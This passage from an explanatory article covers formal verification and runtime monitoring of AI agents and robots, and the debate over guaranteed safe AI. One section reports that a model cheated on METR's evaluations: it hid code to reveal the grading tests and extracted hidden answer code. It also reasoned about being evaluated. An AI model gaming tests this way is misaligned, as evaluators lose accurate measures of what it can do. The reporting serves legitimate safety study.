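4. Every subtask produces a result. Every tool and every other agent must answer, and the answer must settle the subtask instead of asking for more information.
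5. The host combines the results and replies. It must not crash before then.

Allegrini and colleagues list most of these stages as separate properties, including that no call to an agent or tool stays pending forever. Proving the first property therefore requires proving or assuming the others. A program can check the dependencies in stage 2 for cycles, and the host's developers control its scheduler, but the tools and other agents may belong to other companies.

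Stage 4 can also lead to circular reasoning, for example when agent A delegates a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A. Each agent's proof relies on the assumption that the other agent responds, so both proofs look complete even though the task may pass between the two forever. Allegrini and colleagues list circular delegation among the faults their framework is meant to expose.

Limiting the number of generations, as with agents that start other agents, also breaks this circle. The last agent in the chain must answer using only its own model and tools, and every other agent relies only on agents further down. If the other assumptions hold, every agent responds, by induction. While agent A waits for B, it must also be able to work on the task B sent back, or the two will deadlock.

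A failed subtask can also prevent the host from ever responding. One safety property allows a subtask to start only after every subtask it depends on is complete, and another allows the host to respond only after it has started every subtask. If a subtask fails permanently, any subtask that depends on it can never start, so the host is never allowed to respond. This violates the first property, which requires a response. To avoid this, designers have to count a failed subtask as complete or give the host a fallback that always works.

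If failures count as results, "I could not complete your request" is a valid response. The property then guarantees that a customer who asks to cancel a reservation will get a response, but not that the agent will cancel it.

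## Timeouts and monitors: what can be checked while the system runs

The proof that a host agent answers every request assumes that every tool returns. Nobody can establish this in advance for a tool that another company runs, but a program called a monitor can watch the calls as they happen. In runtime verification, the monitor compares the events of a run with a formal property. Unlike a model checker, which covers every run of a model, a monitor covers one run of the real system, up to the present moment.

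### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives a monitor three possible verdicts. It reports "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "violated" if none does, and "inconclusive" if the answer depends on what happens next.

| Time | Event | "Eventually done" | "Done within 60 seconds" |
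|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent requests the refund | not yet known | not yet known |
| 45 s | The status is "pending" | not yet known | not yet known |
| 61 s | The status is still "pending" | not yet known | violated |
| 90 s | The money arrives | satisfied | violated |

A monitor can never report "eventually done" as violated, because no finite observation can refute a liveness property. It can report a missed deadline, such as one for a payment, and that violation stands even if the money arrives later.

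A monitor can never reach a definite verdict on G(request → F response), because an open request may still get its response and a later request may go unanswered. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, the same three researchers split the inconclusive verdict in two. A monitor can then report "possibly violated" while a request is open and "possibly satisfied" otherwise. Both verdicts are useful to an operator, but neither is final. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes when a property is violated and adds 1 to a watchdog counter when the verdict is inconclusive. An operator who acts when such a counter reaches a limit is in effect requiring a response by a deadline, rather than eventually.

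### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Many monitors also intervene. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If a run is unacceptable so far, the monitor must stop it now, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before that step. An unacceptable beginning must therefore make the whole run unacceptable.
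3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets these requirements is a safety property. A monitor can enforce "send no message after reading a file" by stopping the program just before it sends one. It can't enforce "deliver every order that a customer has paid for", because stopping a program doesn't make it deliver anything.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is the policy that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program, so the wait continues. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

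Soteria's monitor blocks a forbidden tool call and lets the agent try something else. According to Schneider, letting a monitor notify the program instead of stopping it doesn't expand the set of policies it can enforce. A monitor that can hold actions back or insert its own can enforce more policies. For example, it could delay a payment until the seller has delivered, but only if the payment goes through the monitor.

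Enforcement also depends on the monitor detecting every relevant action. As Schneider notes, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the policy's definition of "send" has to include them all. This is hard to achieve for an LLM agent that can run arbitrary commands. The agent must also be unable to modify the monitor.

### Choosing a timeout

A longer timeout cuts off fewer runs that would have succeeded but wastes more time on runs that never will. Suppose that of 100 agent runs, 70 finish after 10 seconds, 20 finish after 100 seconds and 10 never finish. A 15-second timeout cuts off the 20 slower runs and wastes 150 seconds in total on the 10 that never finish. Raising the timeout to 110 seconds lets the 20 slower runs finish but wastes 1,100 seconds on the other 10.

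| Timeout | Runs that finish | Runs cut off that would have finished | Total running time | Time per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 | 90 | 500 s | – |
| 15 s | 70 | 20 | 1,150 s | 16 s |
| 60 s | 70 | 20 | 2,500 s | 36 s |
| 110 s | 90 | 0 | 3,800 s | 42 s |
| 600 s | 90 | 0 | 8,700 s | 97 s |

A timeout of 60 seconds finishes no more runs than one of 15 seconds and takes more than twice as long, so the choice is between 15 and 110 seconds. The 110-second timeout gets 20 more results than the 15-second one but takes 2,650 more seconds, or about 133 seconds per extra result. It is worthwhile if each extra result is worth more than that time.

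If the agent can try again, the choice of timeout depends on why some runs are slow. If the slowness is random, each new attempt has a 70% chance of finishing in 10 seconds, and three 15-second attempts complete 97.3% of tasks. But if some tasks are harder than others, the 20 slow ones will time out on every 15-second attempt.

An engineer who doesn't know why some attempts are slow can allow 15 seconds for the first attempt and 110 for the second. If the slowness is due to chance, this completes 97 of 100 tasks and takes 2,290 seconds in total, on average. If it is due to the task, this completes 90 and takes 4,250 seconds, only 450 more than giving each task a single long attempt.

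The distribution of run times has to come from runs that had enough time. Logs from a system with a 60-second timeout would show that 70 runs finished and 30 were cut off, but not that 20 of those 30 would have finished with another 40 seconds.

### What a cut-off leaves behind

If an agent charges a customer's card and times out before booking the seat, the customer has paid but has no seat. Schneider discusses a policy under which a seller, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except serve that customer. A seller that stops after taking the money satisfies this policy. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, so no monitor can enforce it by stopping the seller.

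If the timeout expires while the agent is waiting for the bank's reply, the agent has no record of whether the payment went through, and repeating the request could charge the customer twice. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore duplicates, so that the agent can safely repeat the request.

Stopping safely therefore requires a separate proof that, from every state in which the timeout can occur, the clean-up procedure finishes and leaves the customer with either both a charge and a seat or neither. This is a claim of total correctness about a second program, which must handle many more starting states than the agent. The monitor must also interrupt the agent early enough for the clean-up to finish. If the clean-up can take 5 seconds and the overall limit is 60, the monitor has to interrupt the agent after 55.

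Stopping a robot can be dangerous too. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, distinguish several kinds of safety. Passive safety requires only that the robot never collide with anything while it is moving, so the robot may stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to avoid it.

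For passive safety, the robot may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed and ε the longest time between the robot's decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes, and the third allows for the robot accelerating until its next decision. Passive friendly safety adds V·τ + V²/(2b_o), the distance that an obstacle with reaction time τ and braking power b_o needs to stop.

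Suppose both speeds are 1 m/s, all accelerations are 1 m/s², ε is 0.05 s and τ is 0.5 s. The formulas then require 1.70 metres for passive safety and 2.70 metres for passive friendly safety. (For the first case, the paper's table of examples lists 0.61 metres, which is the value for a stationary obstacle.)

### Proving that the robot reaches its waypoint

A robot can avoid causing collisions by never moving, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can reach a destination. They used hybrid systems, models that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion, and checked the proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The proofs hold for all parameter values that meet the stated conditions.

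In the simplest case, the robot drives along a straight line and has to stop within a distance Δ of a waypoint. The theorem states that at least one run enters this region and that no run goes past it. It requires the following:

- The robot starts at rest outside the region and faces the waypoint.
- Its engine and brakes work.
- It makes a new decision at least every ε seconds.
- Its approach speed w satisfies w·ε + w²/(2b) < 2Δ, so that it can still stop inside the region if it enters just after making a decision.

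With w = 1 m/s and the same values for b and ε, the region has to be more than 0.55 metres long.

"At least one run" is the guarantee of a weak solution. The model allows the robot to stay where it is at every decision, so some of its runs never arrive. To prove that every run arrives, Mitsch and colleagues removed the options of braking and waiting at will before the robot reaches the region, and added a deadline. If the robot starts at rest at a distance d from the region, the deadline must be longer than

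w/A + d/w + w/b + ε.

These terms cover the time the robot needs to accelerate, drive to the region, stop, and react to the order. For d = 10 metres, the total is 12.05 seconds. By the theorem, the robot is standing still inside the region when the deadline expires in every run.

Neither of these proofs includes obstacles. For a robot that has to cross an intersection while a moving obstacle is also crossing it, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle always stays above some minimum speed. Without this assumption, the obstacle could stay in the intersection forever, and no controller could get the robot across.

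### ModelPlex: checking that the model still fits

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof for a hybrid system is about a model, and applies to a real robot only as far as the model is adequate. ModelPlex checks whether the model is adequate during operation. It derives a monitor from the verified model, with a proof that the monitor is correct.

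At each sample, the monitor compares the current measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model allows the change. For the ground robot, it checks among other things that:

- the obstacle's speed is at most V;
- the robot has made its decision in time;
- if the controller has chosen to accelerate, the acceleration is within the physical limits and the distance is safe.

The monitor checks each of the controller's decisions, and if a check fails, a fail-safe action such as braking takes over. The controller itself can therefore be unverified, and can even be a neural network. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends this method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

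The monitor detects a false assumption about the surroundings only after the surroundings have violated it. Suppose the obstacle in the example approaches at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The robot needs one second to stop, during which it travels half a metre and the obstacle travels two metres. If they are 1.70 metres apart, they collide before the robot stops, even if it brakes at once.

Mitsch and colleagues claim only that ModelPlex carries safety proofs over to the real robot. If somebody parks in the intersection, a monitor can detect that the obstacle has fallen below its minimum speed, but braking won't get the robot across.

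*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of LLM agents. The system generates a protocol for coordinating the agents, repairs it until it passes an exhaustive check by the model checker TLC, and then monitors whether the agents keep to it. It produced a verified protocol for all 48 test tasks. In a comparison that changed only the protocol, verification reduced the share of runs that deadlocked or livelocked from 31.1% to 14.1%, according to the conference summary. TLC checks the protocol, not the language models, so an agent that never sends its next message can still hold up all the others.

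### Learning a model from the agent's own runs

Most LLM agents have no verified model to compare them with. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes learning one while the agent runs.

1. A developer defines a list of states, such as "collecting information" or "fix succeeded", and the properties to check.
2. AgentGuard records each tool call as a step from one state to another.
3. It estimates the probability of each step from how often it has occurred, which gives a Markov decision process.
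4. From time to time, the model checker Storm computes quantities such as the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of steps to completion.
5. If a value crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. The paper shows that this is possible, but does not report how accurate the predictions are or how much the checking slows the agent down.

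The maximum probability of success can also be misleading, because it applies only if the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose one action leads to a fix half the time and another only 10% of the time, and the agent picks the better one in a quarter of cases. The maximum is 50%, but the agent actually succeeds 20% of the time. Similarly, even when the minimum number of steps is low, the agent may keep choosing actions that return it to earlier states.

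A learned model also omits events that have not happened yet. The office door that jams on 1% of pushes has a 61% chance of not jamming in 50 pushes. If it doesn't jam, a model learned from those pushes will contain no jams. A model checker will then compute that the robot gets in with probability 1, which is correct for the model, but the true probability is 95.2%. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

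Having to define the states by hand is another limitation. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives them from recorded runs instead, and *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help group similar situations.

### What ProbGuard measured

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. The chain includes the agent's usual choices, so its predictions don't assume that the agent makes the best ones. During a run, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that, from the current state, the agent will stay safe. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ.

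ProbGuard predicts missed deadlines by adding a countdown to the model. For example, when a traffic light turns green and the road is clear, the countdown starts at 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds. If the car moves off in time, the countdown resets. If the countdown runs out first, the model enters a violation state. Predicting whether the car will respond in time therefore means predicting whether the model will avoid this state.

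Each new prediction took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests, as long as one control cycle. These tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. The table shows the average warning time in four of them.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
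| Failing to stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |

The lowest threshold produced no false alarms, but a warning a hundredth of a second ahead is too late to stop a car.

The experiment on household tasks used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and compared two responses to a warning. Adding the warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. The strictest setting, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more than adding the warning did.

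### What a learned probability guarantees

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To avoid treating unseen steps as impossible, they add 1 to the count of every step the developer has marked as possible. If the office door opens on 10 of 50 pushes and never jams, the counts become 11 for opening, 41 for staying shut and 1 for jamming. The estimated chance of eventually getting in is then 11/12, or about 92%. It would be 100% if the developer had not marked jamming as possible.

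The guarantee assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. An agent that behaves differently as its history grows violates this assumption unless the states record the relevant history. The guarantee can also require a prohibitive amount of data. The amount grows with the square of a number that measures how much small errors in the steps affect the final probability, which for driving is between 10 million and 100 million. The driving tests used only 30 recorded runs per scenario and dropped the added counts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the models, so the warning times are experimental results without a proved error bound.

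When a system combines several uncertain checks, they may fail together. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of messages that contain private data. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of these messages, but if they always miss the same ones, the figure is 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a policy, and these bounds hold however such errors are correlated. For the two detectors, the bound on a double miss would be 5%. The bound still depends on a correct error rate for each detector, which somebody has to measure on the kind of messages the agent will send.

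## Where proofs and deployed behaviour part

Every guarantee in formal methods depends on assumptions in this way:

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → P,

where P is the property, such as F goal, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. If an assumption is false, the proof no longer applies, although P may still be true. If P turns out to be false, at least one assumption was false too, but the proof doesn't identify which. The assumptions behind the proofs so far fall into six kinds.

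| Assumption | A failure when it is false | How somebody could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the surroundings is right | The lock breaks, the model has no broken locks, and the robot pushes forever | A monitor such as ModelPlex finds measurements that the model doesn't allow |
| Outcomes are fair, or independent of one another | Somebody holds the door shut whenever the robot comes, so every retry fails | Later attempts succeed less often than first attempts |
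| Every component returns | The agent waits forever for a web server | A timeout expires |
| The code behaves as the model does | Two tasks deadlock, as in the Remote Agent, in code that nobody had modelled | Engineers test the code, or check whether the model allows its recorded runs |
| The goal statement captures what the user wants | The robot delivers one of two parcels and stops | A person inspects the result, or a deliberately wrong plan passes the check |
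| The proof tools are correct | A checker accepts a certificate that a solvable problem has no solution | Engineers give the tool false claims and see whether it rejects them |

Failures of the first four kinds usually leave evidence in a run, such as an impossible measurement or a missing reply. A wrong goal statement may leave none, because a monitor built from the same statement will report success. A long record of good runs is also weak evidence that a system works correctly, as the Remote Agent's deadlock showed.

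Small doubts about the assumptions add up. If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the six assumptions, the chance that all six hold is about 74% when the doubts are independent, and may be as low as 70% when they are not.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines which assumptions fail in practice. A distributed system runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data, so the service survives if one crashes. The servers keep their copies consistent by following a protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly.

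The researchers found 16 bugs when they studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with a fuzzer, a program that creates conditions such as lost or duplicated messages and failed disk operations. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, occurred in the others.

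| System | Properties its developers set out to prove | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Safety and liveness | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | Safety | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Safety | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Developers describe its behaviour in the proof but usually don't verify the code. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and the proofs for Verdi and Chapar did not rule out crashes or hangs. IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs, but it had the fewest unverified components, so its liveness proof may not explain this.

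In one of these bugs, Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages, while the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network. If even one message was lost, the receiving server's clients never saw the update, and the server might reject later updates that depended on it. In another bug, Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

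A third bug made verified code crash. When a Verdi server has been offline, another server lists the requests it missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. The list is finite, so the function always terminates in the mathematics of the proof. On a real computer, each unfinished call uses stack memory, and after more than 500,000 missed requests the server making the list ran out of it and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the remaining servers one after another.

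Both specification bugs would let a faulty program pass verification. Chapar's developers wanted to check that whenever a user can see a post about a new photo, the photo is there too. Their assertion tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it was always true. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Its code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement.

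The verification tools could report success when verification had not finished. IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The program that managed the verification read only the first line of output, which reported no errors, and missed the line about the crash. It therefore reported every program as verified, even those with false assertions. The verifier also reported that the files had passed if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS.

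### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems and found none. For comparison, they read a year of confirmed, serious bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these protocol bugs.

They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence for verification, since programmers usually make mistakes in the parts that were verified. An error in a verified component survives only if a matching error in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a single error in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

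The bugs also lay in the pieces that join verified code to everything else. These typically amount to a few hundred lines, so engineers can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It includes the fuzzer, gives the verifier programs that should fail, and disables random parts of a verified program to see whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification doesn't require the disabled part. For three functions in IronFleet, revealing the missing requirement took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average. The toolkit doesn't detect the stack overflow, the misplaced assertion or the interrupted verifier.

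Three prototypes from before 2017 cannot provide a failure rate for verified software today, but later work has found errors in similar places, such as the bug Nicodemus found in the checker Helve. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) addresses differences between model and code in ZooKeeper, one of the four unverified systems in the 2017 comparison. It models recently changed parts of the code in detail and the rest coarsely, which keeps the number of states manageable. This revealed six severe bugs, and ZooKeeper's developers adopted the fixes.

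The same gap affects programs that implement Raft, the protocol in Verdi. Raft has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* points out that programmers still make mistakes when they turn it into production code, and that the specification doesn't cover everything a product needs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also expects implementations written without a formal specification to have many more bugs.

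### Passing the test without doing the task

A goal statement can be wrong even if every other assumption holds, and a capable system may find and exploit the error. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

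GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate.

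| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The tasks cannot reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The first and last estimates use the same runs and differ only in whether passing the test counts as doing the task, yet one is more than 20 times the other.

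A proof that the agent passes the goal test inherits this ambiguity. Write "test" for "the test passes" and "done" for "the user has what they asked for". A model checker may prove F test, but what the user needs is F done. To get from one to the other, somebody also has to establish

G(test → done),

and every successful cheat is a run in which this is false.

Requiring a stronger guarantee can even favour cheating. Suppose a scanner just inside the office reads labels, and the delivery robot's goal test is that the scanner has read the parcel's label. The robot can carry the parcel in, or peel off the label and slide it under the door. The door may stay shut, so retrying until the robot can carry the parcel in is only a strong cyclic solution. Sliding the label under the door always works, so it is a strong solution and needs no fairness assumption. A planner that looks for a strong solution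 will therefore choose to slide the label, and its proof that the robot reaches the goal in two steps will be valid even though the parcel stays in the corridor.

The owner can add a rule that the label must stay on the parcel, but this rules out only one trick. Soteria's airline rules had a similar gap that let an agent upgrade a ticket in order to cancel it.

A proof can be harder to cheat than a set of tests, as David Dalrymple, then director of a programme on verified AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected answers, but it cannot store answers for infinitely many inputs, so a proof for all inputs rules out this trick. But if the theorem requires only that the output be in order, a program that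 always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and somebody has to notice if that requirement is missing.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

A sorting program needs only a short specification. Researchers disagree about whether proofs can also cover AI systems that act in the open world, among people, markets and living things. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that they can, using three components:

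- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. "Safety" here covers any important requirement, including liveness properties.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove claims about outcomes, such as that an action won't injure anyone. This requires a world model, because without one a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. The AI system itself can be a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or each of its outputs.

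"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof that a step limit stops an LLM agent comes close to level 5, since it assumes only that every call returns.

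Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which makes this concern more concrete. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory.

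They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved correct for n steps in the model works in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Somebody has to justify that number, probably with measurements, which brings back some of the problems of testing. An adversary can also look for situations where the model is wrong.

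Second, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. A system might also predict the world well without giving people a model they can audit.

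Their last reply, the strongest of the three, is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true.

### The case against

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has turned the relevant parts of the world into such a system. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software had no internal errors of certain kinds, but they did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate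 only from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is a harder case, because proving that a machine for making DNA can never produce anything harmful would require predicting how any new virus affects a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point.

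In a comment below the post, a reader objects that Dickson is attacking a stronger claim than the proposals require. A DNA machine could come with a proof that it cannot make certain listed pathogens, and that proof would not require simulating the human body. This goal is much more realistic, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Dickson also argues that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the program they are using is the one in the proof. Checking would require continuous inspections of hardware and code, which AI companies might refuse.

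Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dickson had already questioned how useful such limits would be, noting that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far less reassuring than a guarantee. A limit is useful only if it is low enough for the danger involved and somebody can justify the probabilities behind it.

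### Proving that a program harms nothing else

In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who had worked with Max Tegmark on a proposal for provably safe systems, argued that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a small trusted program like Lean's kernel could check the proof with little computation.

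Another participant, who also favours software that comes with proofs, raised a problem that a better prover would not solve. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happen to trigger an unknown bug there. To prove that a program never does this, its developers would need a specification of every system it might affect, including the bugs. They could prove that a program affects nothing, but such a program would be useless. If this is out of reach for software, whose behaviour engineers can reproduce exactly, it is even further out of reach for biology.

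Omohundro described his own aim more narrowly, as proving that infrastructure such as hardware and cryptography resists every attacker in a specified class. In the database example, the proof would be about the server instead of the program that contacts it. That claim is more manageable because the server's owners have its code and can state what it should do. But another commenter noted that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

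Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, considers Dickson's post and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive published critiques, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One reason he gives is that systems restricted to verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI.

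In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic doubts that anyone can build a world model that covers everything that might happen and still allows a useful proof. The robot at the intersection shows the difficulty. Its proof depends on a model in which the obstacle can't stop, so it doesn't cover a driver who parks there.

Monitors such as ModelPlex check whether the model behind a guarantee still fits the system's actual behaviour. The critic also argues that monitoring a system would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee, but this overlooks such monitors.

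### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, tries to put these ideas into practice. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

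Both plans have changed. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. ARIA therefore cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised models, because it expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

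The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, but existing projects of this kind, such as one on medicine supply chains, will run as scheduled.

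There is good evidence that verified software can resist attacks. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The main obstacle has been the effort of writing proofs, which grows quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that effort.

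Ammann's thesis also addresses several of the critics' concerns. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds tools that help people audit them. The thesis includes monitors that compare observations with the model. Ammann acknowledges that a regulator or customer needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question, which was Dickson's point about the machine.

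ARIA's stated reasons for the change of course are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. Electricity grids and clinical trials remain among its longer-term targets, so the change doesn't show that ARIA has accepted the case against proofs for the open world. But success in cybersecurity would not settle the dispute over such proofs, because Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already support verified software. Ammann lists how quickly the methods can spread to other fields as an open question. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not decided whether to fund another round of applications that year.
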